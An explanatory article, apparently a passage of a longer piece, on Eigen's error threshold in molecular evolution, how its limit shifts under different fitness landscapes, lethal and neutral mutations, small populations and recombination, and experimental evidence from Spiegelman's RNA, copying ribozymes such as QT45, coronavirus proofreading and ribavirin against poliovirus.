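Random changes often produce a particular five-symbol message, but almost never a particular 50-symbol one. Bull and colleagues show in a model with two types that even a little back mutation keeps the two growth rates from crossing, so strictly there is no threshold. As back mutation becomes rarer, the rates come so close to crossing that the difference has no biological meaning. This is the case for long sequences, and Berger and Cerf's exact threshold holds only in the limit of infinite length.

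### Only symbols that affect selection count

L in the formula is the number of symbols that must be right for the molecule to keep its advantage, which can be far smaller than the molecule's total. Suppose a molecule has 1,000 letters, but changes in 800 of them do not affect its copying rate. All sequences with the other 200 letters intact then count as a single type. A copy stays within this type with probability q^200, so at an error rate of 1 per cent and σ = 10 the type persists at 4 per cent of the population, even though the molecule is more than four times as long as L_max.

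This does not protect the 800 neutral letters, however far the 200 important letters are below the threshold. The neutral letters change at random, like the bit in the previous section that crossed a hundred noisy lines without repair and was wrong at the end with probability 0.43. Selection preserves a symbol only if an error in it reduces the number of copies, and an error in a symbol that matters a great deal to someone reading the message may have no such effect.

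Eigen had a related reason for doubting that counting letters could measure biological information. He called the information that evolution produces "valued" information, and wrote that one can infer little about its functional significance from the number of bits. Two molecules of equal length can therefore be in quite different positions relative to the threshold.

### Losing the master is not extinction

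Above the threshold, the population in Eigen's model stays the same size, because the equation always sets the outflow equal to the production of new molecules. The model describes which sequences make up a population of fixed size, so we can't use it to determine whether the population would survive.

Bull and colleagues illustrate the distinction by letting the population size vary. In one of their examples, a master leaves three offspring and a mutant leaves two. A fraction 2μ of the master's offspring become mutants, and a fraction μ of the mutant's offspring die from further mutations. Each master therefore leaves an average of 3(1 − 2μ) masters, and each mutant leaves 2(1 − μ) surviving mutants. At μ = 0.25 both numbers are 1.5. Just above this value, the mutant multiplies faster and the master disappears, but the population still grows by about half every generation. It shrinks only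 when μ exceeds 0.5 and each mutant leaves fewer than one surviving mutant on average.

The error threshold thus depends on how the replacement rates compare with each other, while extinction depends on whether the highest rate is below one. With other numbers, a population can die out before it reaches the error threshold, while the master is still its most successful member.

One common approximation can cause confusion because it assumes that mutants arise only from the master and make no copies of their own. When the master's share reaches zero, the whole calculated population therefore reaches zero too. Schuster plots this version above his full solution, in which the total stays constant and the mixture becomes uniform. He also notes that the calculated shares don't depend on population size as long as some population remains, and he objects to using the equation for viruses that a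 treatment drives to extinction.

### What Eigen and Schuster added in 1977

Eigen and Schuster returned to the maximum length in 1977, in the first of three papers on what they called the hypercycle. They now focused on the stability of the whole quasispecies, and wrote that evolution is fastest at the threshold but that all accumulated information is lost beyond it. They stated that the number of symbols in a self-reproducing unit has a limit "inversely proportional to the average error rate per symbol". Altenberg (2019) quotes this statement in *How Much Information Can Natural Selection Maintain?* and disputes that it holds for every fitness landscape.

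They also compared the limit with data on how accurately RNA and DNA copy themselves, and found a problem for the origin of life. Accurate copying needs enzymes, which are proteins, and a cell needs elaborate machinery to translate nucleic acids into proteins. The instructions for the enzymes and machinery are long, but without the enzymes, copying is too inaccurate to preserve them. Three letters of nucleic acid specify one amino acid, so a protein of 100 amino acids takes 300 letters. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a message of that length survives only if the master copies itself more than 20 times as fast as its competitors, and translation machinery requires much more than one protein.

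Dividing the instructions among several independent short molecules does not get around the limit, because the molecules compete with each other. Three molecules of 200 letters each could hold 600 letters in total, and each would be below the limit of 230, but the one copied fastest would displace the other two along with the instructions they carry.

Eigen and Schuster therefore proposed linking the molecules in a ring, the hypercycle, in which each helps the next copy itself and the last helps the first. If one becomes very common, it speeds up the copying of its neighbour instead of driving it out. According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics*, the molecules' shares of the population settle at a stable balance if the ring has up to four members. With five or more, the balance is unstable, although no member dies out. The ring lets a population hold more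 information than any one molecule could, but each molecule still has to be short enough to survive its own copying errors.

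## Which assumptions the threshold depends on, 1982 to 2025

Much of the error threshold's fame comes from graphs that Jörg Swetina and Peter Schuster published in 1982. In a typical graph, for messages of 20 symbols, the population stays clustered around the master until the error rate reaches about 11 per cent, and then spreads abruptly over all possible sequences. *On the behavior of the leading eigenvalue of Eigen's evolutionary matrices* (Semenov, Bratus and Novozhilov, 2014) points out that both the graphs and the formula that fits them well assume the single-peak landscape. Eigen's maximum length also assumes that the population is practically infinite, that faulty copies can still multiply, and that copies never exchange parts. Changing any of these assumptions can move the limit, and some changes remove it.

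### A reward for each correct symbol

On a single-peak landscape, a molecule with one wrong symbol is no better off than one with fifty. Suppose instead that each correct symbol multiplies the copying rate by 1 + s, so that one error makes a molecule slightly slower and a second error makes it slightly slower again. Biologists call such a landscape multiplicative. Each symbol then behaves like a message of length one, whose correct version copies itself 1 + s times as fast as the wrong version. For such a message, Eigen's condition σq^L > 1 becomes

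(1 − u)(1 + s) > 1.

The result no longer depends on the length L. At an error rate of 1 per cent, selection can preserve any symbol that raises the copying rate by slightly more than 1 per cent, whether the molecule has 100 symbols or a million.

This agrees with Eigen's formula, because the superiority σ now grows with length. A molecule with every symbol right copies itself (1 + s)^L times as fast as one with every symbol wrong. If we use that ratio for σ, then ln σ is L ln(1 + s), so both sides of Eigen's condition are proportional to L, and L cancels.

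With s = 0.1, this requires a superiority of about 14,000 for 100 symbols and more than 10^41 for 1,000. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007), in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*, call it "hardly realistic" that every added symbol should multiply the copying rate by the same factor. The ratio alone may not be absurd, since a molecule with hundreds of errors might hardly copy itself at all, but it is harder to believe that the thousandth symbol matters as much as the tenth.

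The limit returns if the total advantage is fixed. Suppose a tenfold advantage is spread evenly over L symbols, so that each multiplies the copying rate by 10^(1/L). At 1 per cent error, selection can maintain every symbol only up to a length of 229, which is Eigen's limit for a superiority of 10. Takeuchi and Hogeweg also found in their model that, with a fixed total advantage, the number of errors per copy that a population can tolerate doesn't depend on length.

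Single-peak and multiplicative landscapes differ in epistasis, meaning that the effect of one error depends on which others are already there. On a single peak, the first error removes the whole advantage and later ones do no further harm, which Semenov and colleagues describe as the extreme form of diminishing returns. A multiplicative landscape has no epistasis. Theorists had worked out by 1997 that the threshold, in the strict sense, disappears if each further error does more damage than the one before. The inverse relation between length and error rate therefore depends strongly on the landscape.

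Semenov and colleagues looked for an estimate of the critical error rate that would work on any landscape. They proved bounds for the single peak, used them to conjecture a general estimate, and compared it with computed populations. In the general estimate, which has numerical support but no proof, the critical rate need not fall as 1/L. The multiplicative landscape already shows that the 1/L rule isn't universal.

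### Information without complete copies

Altenberg's objection to Eigen and Schuster depends on the multiplicative landscape. He measures the information that selection maintains by how far the population's mixture of sequences departs from an even mixture of all possible sequences. On this landscape, the total information is the information per symbol multiplied by the number of symbols, so it grows without limit as molecules get longer. Altenberg plots the result for molecules of 10,000 symbols in a two-letter alphabet. The table below applies his formula with s = 0.1 and adds the share of complete copies for a molecule of 100 symbols.

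| Error rate u | Molecules with a given symbol right | Information in 10,000 symbols | Complete copies at 100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 9,130 bits | 33% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 5,340 bits | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 980 bits | practically none |
| 0.1 | 59% | 240 bits | practically none |
| 0.2 | 54% | 36 bits | practically none |

The transition near u = 0.09, where (1 − u)(1 + s) falls below 1, is smooth because back mutation is common for a single symbol. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the population still holds about 240 bits, although each copy of a 10,000-symbol molecule contains 1,000 new mistakes on average. On a single peak with a superiority of 10, the longest message that could survive this error rate has about 22 symbols.

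The last column is less encouraging, because at 1 per cent error the average 100-symbol molecule has ten wrong symbols and almost no molecule is complete. With the same length and error rate, about 30 per cent of the molecules in a single-peak population are complete copies, even with a superiority of only 10. The multiplicative master copies far faster than a molecule with every symbol wrong, but only 10 per cent faster than a molecule with one error, so selection against slightly faulty copies is weak. Taking the most common symbol at each position across many molecules would still recover all 100 symbols.

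Altenberg's second example is a landscape for sequences of 15 symbols, on which the copying rate goes up and down as errors accumulate. As the error rate rises, the population passes four thresholds, where it switches between sequences of mostly 0s and sequences of mostly 1s. The average copying rate declines smoothly throughout. The information dips at each threshold and then recovers, so a population can lose its most common sequence without losing its information.

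He also cites work from 2002 by Joachim Hermisson and colleagues, who separated four events that people had been calling the error threshold:

- a kink in the average copying rate
- the loss of the master
- the complete loss of information
- a jump in the average number of errors per molecule

On Eigen's landscape all four happen at the same error rate, but on other landscapes they may happen at different rates or not at all. Altenberg concludes that saying some viruses copy themselves "near the error threshold" may not have a defined meaning.

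### When most errors are fatal

In Eigen's model, all faulty copies continue to multiply, but many real mutations are lethal. In a 2005 review, the biologist Claus Wilke argued that no error threshold can exist if some sequences are lethal. He relied on a 1993 proof by Günter Wagner and Peter Krall.

Wagner and Krall arranged sequences in a chain by their number of errors. If copying rates keep falling towards zero along the chain, the best sequence keeps some share of the population however high the mutation rate, because copies with many errors leave too few descendants to displace it. If copying rates stay above some positive minimum, faulty copies can accumulate, and they displace the best sequence when the mutation rate is high enough.

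Takeuchi and Hogeweg objected to the chain model, in which a sequence can mutate only into its neighbour. Real copying can repair one error and introduce another in the same step, so a molecule with five errors can produce a different molecule with five errors. But any mistake in copying the master produces a mutant. A group of mutants with the same number of errors therefore loses fewer members to copying mistakes than the master does, which helps the group compete with the master.

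To test the effect of lethality, they computed populations in which each error reduces the copying rate by 1 per cent. Without lethal sequences, the master's share declined smoothly as the error rate rose, and there was no threshold. When they made 95 per cent of all possible sequences lethal, spread evenly among the rest, the decline became a sharp threshold. Lethality probably has this effect because it removes most of the slightly faulty sequences around the master, leaving it almost alone, as on a landscape with a single peak.

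In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's calculations, the tolerable error rate rises with the share of lethal sequences, because fewer mutants can compete with the master sequence. For any given share, however, the tolerable rate still falls as the sequence gets longer. If faulty copies decay much faster than the master, the master can remain the most common sequence at every error rate.

In the extreme case, every copying error is fatal, so the master has no competitors, but it can still die out. Velten, Pinheiro and Castro e Silva (2024), in *Extended error threshold mechanism in quasispecies theory via population dynamics*, model this case with organisms that each leave σ offspring and then die. The population grows if σq^L > 1. This is Eigen's condition, but here it separates survival from extinction.

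A simulation of 1,000 organisms, each with two offspring and an error rate of 1 per cent, used messages of 68 to 71 symbols. The exact limit is 68.97 symbols. At 68 symbols, the population grows by about 1 per cent per generation. At 69, it shrinks by only 0.03 per cent, so it takes a very long time to disappear.

### Harmless errors

Many errors do no damage. If a fraction λ of them is harmless, a copy avoids all harmful errors with probability (1 − u(1 − λ))^L, and the maximum length rises to about

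L_max ≈ ln σ / (u(1 − λ)).

With a superiority of 10 and an error rate of 1 per cent, the limit is 230 symbols if every error is harmful, 460 if half are and 1,150 if a fifth are.

In the previous section's example of neutral letters, errors were harmless only at certain positions, but whether an error does harm can also depend on the rest of the molecule. An RNA molecule folds into a shape that depends on which of its letters pair up. If a change breaks a pair, a matching change in the partner letter can restore both the pair and the shape. Obermayer and Frey (2010), in *Error thresholds for self- and cross-specific enzymatic replication*, cite experiments on RNA enzymes and simulations of RNA folding that found many harmless changes around a good sequence.

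Sequences with the same shape can form a large network, connected by harmless changes. A population can drift through this network until none of its sequences resembles the original, while selection preserves the shape. Above a higher error rate, which theorists call the phenotypic error threshold, the shape is lost too. The formula with λ describes this loss of shape. It applies to a written instruction only if a reworded version still counts as correct.

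Velten and colleagues also extend their model to organisms that survive a fixed number of errors per copying. With two offspring and an error rate of 1 per cent, tolerance for a single error raises the maximum length from 68 symbols to 167 if their survival condition is solved exactly. Their simplified formula gives 118 because it is accurate only when errors per copy are rare. But the model allows one new error at every copying, whatever errors the parent already had, so a surviving organism may have ten errors after ten generations. The extended formula therefore gives the maximum length at which a line of descent can survive, even though its original message may be lost.

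Harmless errors can also allow a sequence to outcompete one that copies itself faster. Suppose two types of molecule compete, each 100 symbols long. Type A copies itself at rate 10, but every error ruins the copy. Type B copies itself at rate 5, but half of its errors are harmless. At an error rate of 1 per cent, A wins because it produces 3.7 working copies per unit of time, compared with 3.0 for B. At 2 per cent, A produces only 1.3 and B produces 1.8, so B wins.

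This is called the survival of the flattest, because B occupies a lower but broader peak in the landscape. B displaces A when the error rate exceeds about 1.4 per cent. If A competed only with ordinary sequences that copy themselves at rate 1, it could survive error rates of up to 2.3 per cent. So a message can disappear well before it reaches its own error threshold if a competitor tolerates copying errors better.

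### Chance in small populations

Eigen's threshold assumes an infinite population, in which chance cannot eliminate the master sequence. In a population of 1,000, a master with a 1 per cent share consists of ten molecules, which can all be lost by chance. When Martin Nowak and Schuster simulated finite populations on a single-peak landscape in 1989, the master's average share followed Eigen's curve at low error rates, then dropped suddenly to nearly zero at an error rate below his threshold. The gap between this lower threshold and Eigen's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the population size, so a population 100 times as large has a gap about a tenth as wide.

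Chance can also degrade a message on a multiplicative landscape, which has no threshold. In the table above, error-free copies of a 100-symbol message make up 3 in 100,000 molecules at an error rate of 1 per cent. A population of 10,000 would usually have no error-free copies and only about three molecules with a single error. Once those three die without leaving exact copies, the best remaining molecules have two errors, and they can be lost in the same way. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this process in 1964. It became known as Muller's ratchet because each loss is almost irreversible when back mutation is rare.

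The ratchet turns faster in small populations and at high error rates. It usually also turns faster when each error does only slight damage, because selection then removes faulty copies slowly. If it continues long enough, molecules or organisms may no longer replace themselves. The population then shrinks, which makes further losses more likely, and it can quickly die out. Most lineages of animals and plants that reproduce without sex last only some 10,000 to 100,000 generations, which fits this picture fairly well. But a few are very old, such as the bdelloid rotifers, a group of tiny water animals.

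The ratchet can also stop, and Schoenmeyr and Wilke (2001) found in *Finite genome size can halt Muller's ratchet* that this can happen even without back mutation. Each turn leaves fewer correct symbols to damage, while the number of new errors per copy stays the same, so a growing share of them falls on symbols that are already wrong. Part of the message is lost before the ratchet stops.

Crosato, Spinney and Morris (2025), in *Stochastic Multistability of Clonallike States in the Eigen Model*, found a complication at very low error rates, which they call a "fidelity catastrophe", although the results above all suggest that more accurate copying is safer. In a small population, one variant may become common by chance. It then leaves more copies because it is common, and if copying is very accurate, nearly all of those copies are identical to it. The variant can take over the whole population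 and persist until a different one replaces it by chance.

They derived a critical population size below which this can happen, which is proportional to the number of possible variants. A molecule of L letters has 4^L variants, far more than the number of molecules in any real population. Taken literally, the result means that no error rate avoids both catastrophes. Crosato and colleagues then simulated populations with only 16 possible variants, the four-symbol messages in a two-letter alphabet. With about 1,600 molecules and an error rate of 0.3 per cent, the mixture fluctuated around Eigen's prediction. With 100 molecules and an error rate of 0.016 per cent, single variants dominated the population one after another, regardless of how similar they were to the master.

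Crosato and colleagues made the master's advantage proportional to the error rate to keep the expected mixtures comparable, so in the second run it was only 0.16 per cent. By a rule of thumb in population genetics, selection outweighs chance if the advantage multiplied by the population size is greater than 1. This product is about 50 in the first run and 0.16 in the second, so chance should dominate the second run anyway. The simulation therefore doesn't show that accurate copying alone can displace a strong master. Crosato and colleagues acknowledge that a master with a large advantage might hold its position for an extremely long time, and that harmless mutations reduce the number of variants that really differ, which would weaken the effect.

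### Mixing parts of different copies

So far each molecule has had one parent, but in recombination a new molecule takes some of its symbols from one parent and the rest from another. Suppose two molecules of 100 symbols each have one error, at different positions, and the offspring takes each symbol from either parent at random. The offspring inherits neither error with probability 1/4. At an error rate of 1 per cent per symbol, copying adds no new errors with probability 0.37, so about 9 per cent of offspring are flawless. Without recombination, only back mutation could correct a molecule's single error, and about 0.4 per cent of its copies would be flawless.

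Recombination can reverse a turn of Muller's ratchet, because the population can rebuild a complete copy as long as each correct symbol survives in some molecule, even if no molecule has them all. Recombination also helps when each further error does more damage than the last. It produces some offspring with fewer errors than either parent and some with more, and selection removes many errors at once when it eliminates the offspring with more.

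On a single-peak landscape, however, recombination can do harm. In the previous section's population with 200 symbols, the average molecule has seven errors. If a master recombines with such a molecule, only one in 128 of their offspring avoids all seven, even before new copying errors. Recombination therefore breaks up most existing masters. Selection does not preserve the correct segments needed to rebuild them, because imperfect copies have no advantage here. In an infinite population on a multiplicative landscape, recombination changes nothing, because errors at different positions are already independent.

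### When only the complete message counts

Eigen's limit holds well beyond the case of a single good sequence. Vishnoi (2013), in *Making Evolution Rigorous*, allowed up to k sequences to have an advantage of at most c-fold, while all others copy themselves at rate 1. He asked at what error rate the population comes within a small distance ε of an even mixture of all sequences. Apart from constant factors, he proved that this rate lies between

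(1/L) ln(c/ε) and (1/L) ln(ckL/ε).

Both bounds fall roughly as 1/L. The number of good sequences appears only inside a logarithm, so going from one good sequence to 1,000 adds only about 7 to the logarithm in the upper bound. Having several good messages instead of one therefore helps very little if only complete messages have an advantage.

Vishnoi's proof assumes that c and k don't depend on length and are small compared with the number of possible sequences. He defends this partly on practical grounds, since researchers can measure the copying rates of only a limited number of sequences and usually treat the rest as equal. This convenience isn't evidence that real molecules behave this way.

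Altenberg's example violates the assumption because each additional correct symbol multiplies the master's advantage. The disagreement about length is therefore largely about how advantage is distributed. A fixed advantage for the complete message limits its length, but separate advantages for its parts need not, provided that each is large enough to offset the errors in its part. If a correct symbol brings no advantage, s is zero, and (1 − u)(1 + s) is less than 1 at any error rate above zero, whatever the message's length.

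## Evidence from RNA molecules and viruses, 1967 to 2026

Four years before Eigen published his theory, a laboratory at the University of Illinois showed that RNA copied repeatedly can lose the parts that don't help it multiply. Later work with RNA enzymes and viruses tested whether copying accuracy limits how much genetic information a population can keep, and whether a drug can push a virus past that limit.

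### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

*An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman, 1967) reports an experiment with Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Its genome is a single RNA molecule of 4,217 letters (*Viruses and Evolution*). Inside a bacterium, this molecule must carry instructions for the virus's coat and part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies it. The test tube already contained replicase and building blocks, so a molecule's success depended only on how fast it multiplied.

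The experimenters let the copying run for 20 minutes, moved 0.02 of the mixture's 0.25 millilitres to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. Each transfer diluted the RNA 12.5-fold, so any type that multiplied too slowly soon vanished. They gradually shortened the copying time to 5 minutes, which favoured the molecules that were copied fastest.

RNA that could infect bacteria stopped appearing after the fourth transfer, and by the ninth no full-length RNA was left. The final molecule had lost 83 per cent of the original sequence and multiplied 15 times as fast, partly because it was shorter and partly because the copying process added letters 2.6 times as fast.

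Copying errors produced the shorter molecules, and selection favoured them because every unnecessary letter took time to copy. The genes were therefore lost through selection, not because errors had overwhelmed it. Neutral letters in Eigen's model change at random but at least stay in the molecule. If a chain of AI agents favoured short handoffs, it could lose the ban on schema rollback in the same way that the virus's RNA lost the gene for its coat.

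Selection preserved what the RNA needed to be copied. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence by which the replicase recognises a template. The replicase could not fully copy random fragments of the viral RNA. Spiegelman's group also repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, which hinders RNA copying. After 25 rounds, three letters of the RNA had changed and it had become more resistant to ethidium bromide.

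Eigen later started an experiment with replicase and building blocks but no RNA. Self-copying RNA appeared anyway and, as *Viruses and Evolution* reports, evolved into a form similar to Spiegelman's final molecule.

### Eigen's paradox and the proposed ways out

Spiegelman's RNA could lose its replicase gene because the experimenters kept supplying the enzyme. The first self-copying molecules had no such supply, and without the enzyme they could not keep the instructions for making it. Eigen and Schuster pointed out this problem in 1977, and biologists call it Eigen's paradox.

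The replicase gene of Qβ has roughly 1,800 letters. At an error rate of 1 per cent per letter, a message of that length would survive on a single-peak landscape only if it copied itself tens of millions of times as fast as its competitors. The gene would also not be enough to copy RNA on its own, because the viral protein it encodes works only with two bacterial proteins.

Eigen and Schuster's hypercycle, the ring of short molecules that help each other multiply, was meant to get around this. Its weakness is that a molecule benefits from receiving help but not from giving it. Suppose a copying error makes the third molecule in the ring respond better to the second but leaves it unable to help the fourth. The faulty version multiplies faster than the useful one and displaces it. The fourth molecule then loses its helper, and the ring breaks down.

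Biologists call such a molecule a parasite. Parasites are a problem for any system in which some molecules copy others. *Survival of RNA Replicators Is Much Easier in Protocells* notes that parasites probably arise often, through copying errors or the chemical formation of new random sequences, and that they destroy the system unless something groups cooperating molecules. This grouping could happen on a surface, where molecules stay near their relatives, or in a protocell, a small compartment that grows and divides. In the paper's model, replicators survive more easily in protocells.

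In 1987, Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter proposed a model of such compartments called the stochastic corrector. Each compartment contains a few copies of several kinds of molecule and grows fastest when it has a good mixture. When it divides, its molecules go into the two halves at random. Some new compartments receive too many parasites and grow slowly, while others receive a good mixture and are favoured by selection because they leave more descendants.

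A gene can persist in a compartment if it helps the whole compartment grow, even if it makes its own molecule slower to copy, whereas in Spiegelman's tubes a gene that didn't speed up its own copying was a burden.

The stochastic corrector also has a limit, because a new compartment may lack some kind of molecule. If each kind is present in five copies, and each copy is equally likely to go into either half, the probability that a given half receives at least one copy of every kind is 73 per cent for ten kinds but only 4 per cent for 100. Ten copies of each kind would raise the 4 per cent to 91 per cent, but larger numbers also make the two halves more alike, which gives selection less variation to act on. As in the hypercycle, each molecule also has to be short.

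*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* describes an experiment with parasitic RNA. The host RNA carries the gene for the viral part of the Qβ replicase. This replicase also copies parasitic RNA, which appears spontaneously and lacks an intact copy of the gene. The experimenters enclosed the RNA in droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre wide and removed 80 per cent of the droplets after every five hours of copying. Hosts and parasites both persisted and diversified. The droplets also contained the bacterial machinery for making proteins, so the experiment shows how a copying system can live with parasites but not how one could begin without that machinery.

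In *Real ribozymes suggest a relaxed error threshold*, Kun, Santos and Szathmáry (2005) used experiments that had altered many letters in two ribozymes, RNA molecules that act as enzymes, to estimate how often a change leaves the function intact. Harmless changes raise the maximum length. At a fidelity of 99.9 per cent per letter, they put the limit well above 7,000 letters, enough for more than 100 genes the size of a transfer RNA, a small molecule that cells use to make proteins. This limit is for preserving the function, not the exact sequence, and it assumes copying about ten times as accurate as RNA-copying ribozymes could then achieve.

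### Ribozymes that copy RNA

An RNA-copying ribozyme could both carry the instruction and copy it. It would need no proteins, so Eigen's paradox reduces to whether the ribozyme can copy RNA accurately enough to preserve a sequence as long as its own.

Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, compared two copying ribozymes of different accuracy. Each copied the hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA, and after each round the experimenters selected copies that could still cut. With the less accurate ribozyme, the population drifted towards random sequences and soon lost the ability to cut. With the more accurate one, the population kept this ability and evolved variants that were easier to copy. The review *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* cites sustained copying of the hammerhead as evidence that a ribozyme can copy accurately enough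 to maintain a function.

This experiment is probably the closest laboratory counterpart to Eigen's threshold, because both populations started from the same RNA sequence and faced selection for the same activity. However, the ribozymes that did the copying were not themselves evolving, and the experimenters chose which function to select for.

A shorter ribozyme would be easier to copy. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (2026), Gianni, Kwok and colleagues searched about 12 trillion random sequences for RNA that could copy other RNA. Eighteen rounds of selection and some trimming produced QT45, a ribozyme of 45 letters, compared with about 150 to 300 for earlier copying ribozymes. QT45 adds letters in groups of three and works in partly frozen water at −7 °C.

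Copying RNA takes two steps, because the first copy is a complementary strand, which then serves as the template for a new original. QT45 performed both steps, but in separate reactions. It made its complementary strand from a mixture of all 64 possible three-letter groups, with a fidelity of 94.1 per cent per letter. To make itself from that strand, it had to be given the right groups and one ready-made piece of six letters, so this step was a weaker test of accuracy.

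The table compares the fidelities that Gianni and colleagues report with the maximum length from Eigen's formula, assuming a superiority of 10.

| Ribozyme and task | Its own length | Fidelity per letter | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| QT45, copying itself into its complementary strand | 45 | 94.1% | 38 |
| QT45, making a hammerhead | 45 | 92.6% | 30 |
| 71-89, on the complementary hammerhead sequence | about 150–300 | 90.9% | 24 |
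| 5TU, making a hammerhead | over 250 | 89.5% | 21 |
| t5+1, earlier measurement | about 150–300 | 97.4% | 87 |

On this estimate, none of the ribozymes copies accurately enough to preserve itself, but QT45 comes close. The estimate is rough. In the 2024 experiment, the hammerhead kept its function when copied by 71-89, the more accurate ribozyme, even though the hammerhead has 33 letters and the table gives a limit of 24 for 71-89. Not every letter of the hammerhead has to be right, and selection for cutting may have given it more than a tenfold advantage. Errors also tend to occur at particular places, so 10.9 per cent of QT45's complementary strands were flawless, rather than the 6.5 per cent expected if errors were independent.

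Gianni and colleagues made a better estimate by measuring how well mutants of QT45 worked and using the results as copying rates in a model. Working variants would make up less than 0.5 per cent of the population at the fidelities they observed, and about 12 per cent at a fidelity of 97.4 per cent.

Their measurements also suggest that smaller ribozymes tolerate changes less well. Most changes to QT45 damaged it, and they did much more harm than changes to 5TU, a ribozyme more than five times as long. If this holds for other small ribozymes, shortening a message removes some of the tolerance on which Kun, Santos and Szathmáry's estimate depends.

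For now, slow copying is a bigger obstacle than low accuracy. In 72 days, the QT45 ribozyme made full-length products from only about 0.2 per cent of the templates. Its half-life is about 117 days, so about 35 per cent of the ribozymes would decay in the same time. A population that copies itself this slowly would die out even if every copy were perfect.

### Longer genomes and more accurate copying

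Viruses with RNA genomes make roughly one error per 1,000 to 100,000 letters copied, according to *Increased Fidelity Reduces Poliovirus Fitness and Virulence under Selective Pressure in Mice*. In *Lethal Mutagenesis, Error Thresholds, and the Fight Against Viruses*, Schuster (2011) estimates that simple RNA viruses make about one error each time they copy their genome, and concludes that they live close to the error threshold. He attributes this to the advantage of mutating quickly to escape the host's defences.

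One error per copy is at Eigen's limit if the master copies itself 2.7 times as fast as its competitors. If it copies itself 10 times as fast, the virus could tolerate more than twice as many errors. The error rate alone therefore isn't enough to determine how close a virus is to the threshold, even if the single-peak landscape is a fair description.

Organisms with DNA genomes illustrate the same difficulty. The geneticist John Drake found that microbes with very different genome lengths all make about 0.003 mutations each time they copy their genome. Their error rate per letter therefore falls in inverse proportion to length, as Eigen's formula might suggest. But 99.7 per cent of the copies are flawless, so the master sequence would need an advantage of only about 0.3 per cent to persist. These microbes are so far below the threshold that something other than the threshold must account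 for most of their accuracy.

Coronaviruses give better support to the idea that long messages need special protection. Their genomes have about 30,000 letters and are some of the longest of any RNA virus. If coronaviruses made two errors per 10,000 letters, each copy would contain six on average, and only one in 400 would be flawless. They copy their RNA far more accurately than this, partly because they have a proofreading enzyme, nsp14-ExoN. When the copying enzyme adds a letter that doesn't match the template, the proofreading enzyme can cut it off so the copying enzyme can try again.

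Proofreading corrects each new strand against its template during copying, whereas selection removes faulty copies afterwards. Proofreading works only while the template is still there, because the new strand alone doesn't show which letters are wrong.

When researchers disabled this enzyme, coronaviruses became up to 300 times as sensitive to drugs that cause mutations. When treated with one of these drugs, a SARS coronavirus without proofreading accumulated 16 times as many mutations as one with it. Without the drug, viruses that lacked proofreading could still multiply. Proofreading may have helped coronaviruses evolve long genomes, but losing it doesn't automatically raise their mutation rate above a fatal limit.

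### Poliovirus under ribavirin

If RNA viruses live near the error threshold, a drug that raises their error rate slightly might destroy them. Early experiments supported this idea. Such drugs sharply reduced the production of infectious poliovirus, although they made mutations only two to three times as common.

Crotty, Cameron and Andino (2001) made a more direct test in *RNA virus error catastrophe*. They treated infected cells with ribavirin, which poliovirus builds into its RNA in place of the letters G or A. Ribavirin can pair with either C or U, so the next copy may contain the wrong letter. They then extracted the viral RNA and put it into fresh cells to measure what proportion was still infectious. A drug that only reduced the amount of RNA would not have changed this proportion.

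Without ribavirin, a genome of 7,441 letters contained about two mutations. With 400 micromoles of ribavirin per litre, it contained about seven, and the RNA lost 95 per cent of its infectivity. With 1,000 micromoles per litre, it contained about 15. *Pushing viruses over the error threshold*, on virology.ws, reports a 99.3 per cent loss of infectivity at this 9.7-fold increase in mutations and calls the result a direct demonstration of error catastrophe.

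The numbers fit about as well with a simpler explanation, in which each additional mutation has a fixed chance of ruining the genome. That chance would have to be about 56 per cent to produce the loss at the lower concentration and about 36 per cent at the higher one. These figures differ only moderately, given how rough the calculation is, so ordinary damage to individual genomes could account for most of the loss. The data do not require a sudden change in which sequences selection can maintain. Such a change would take many generations to observe, and the experiment measured the RNA after a single round of infection.

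When researchers grew poliovirus in increasing concentrations of ribavirin, they obtained a resistant variant with one changed amino acid in its copying enzyme. The new enzyme made fewer errors even without the drug. This is good evidence that mutations contributed to ribavirin's effect on poliovirus. The more accurate virus was less fit in mice, which supports the view that a high error rate has some benefit. However, the altered enzyme may differ in other ways, such as speed, so the result does not show that the lower error rate alone reduced fitness.

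Besides causing copying errors, ribavirin lowers the cell's supply of the building block for G and affects the immune system. *Hydrogen Bonding (Base Pairing) in Antiviral Activity* reports repeated findings that it may not act through copying errors against yellow fever virus and its relatives, or against the family that includes measles. *Lethal Mutagenesis of RNA Viruses and Approved Drugs with Antiviral Mutagenic Activity* describes its mechanism as still largely elusive after almost five decades of clinical use.

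### A separate limit for extinction

Summers and Litwin objected to the whole interpretation in *Examining the theory of error catastrophe* (2006). Like Wilke a year earlier, they argued that the threshold appears only because Eigen's model leaves out lethal mutations. Bull and colleagues, who distinguish loss of the master sequence from extinction, had concluded in 2005 that a virus population killed by a drug has passed the extinction threshold rather than Eigen's.

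Bull, Sanjuán and Wilke (2007), in *Theory of lethal mutagenesis for viruses*, worked out a separate condition. A virus is certain to die out if every version of it leaves, on average, fewer than one descendant that infects a new cell. Let R be the number of cells that the virus from one infected cell would go on to infect if it had no harmful mutations, and let U be the average number of new harmful mutations per genome and copying. In the simplest case, the population dies out if

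R e^(−U) < 1, or U > ln R.

This has the same form as Eigen's limit of ln σ errors per copy, but it replaces σ, the master sequence's superiority, with an absolute number of new infections.

R also depends on the surroundings. In a dish full of susceptible cells it might be 10, and the virus could then withstand up to 2.3 harmful mutations per copy. If an immune response reduced R to 2, the limit would fall to 0.7 without any change in the virus or its error rate. Matuszewski, Ormond and colleagues therefore conclude in their 2017 review, *Two sides of the same coin*, that there is no universal critical mutation rate, even for one species of virus.

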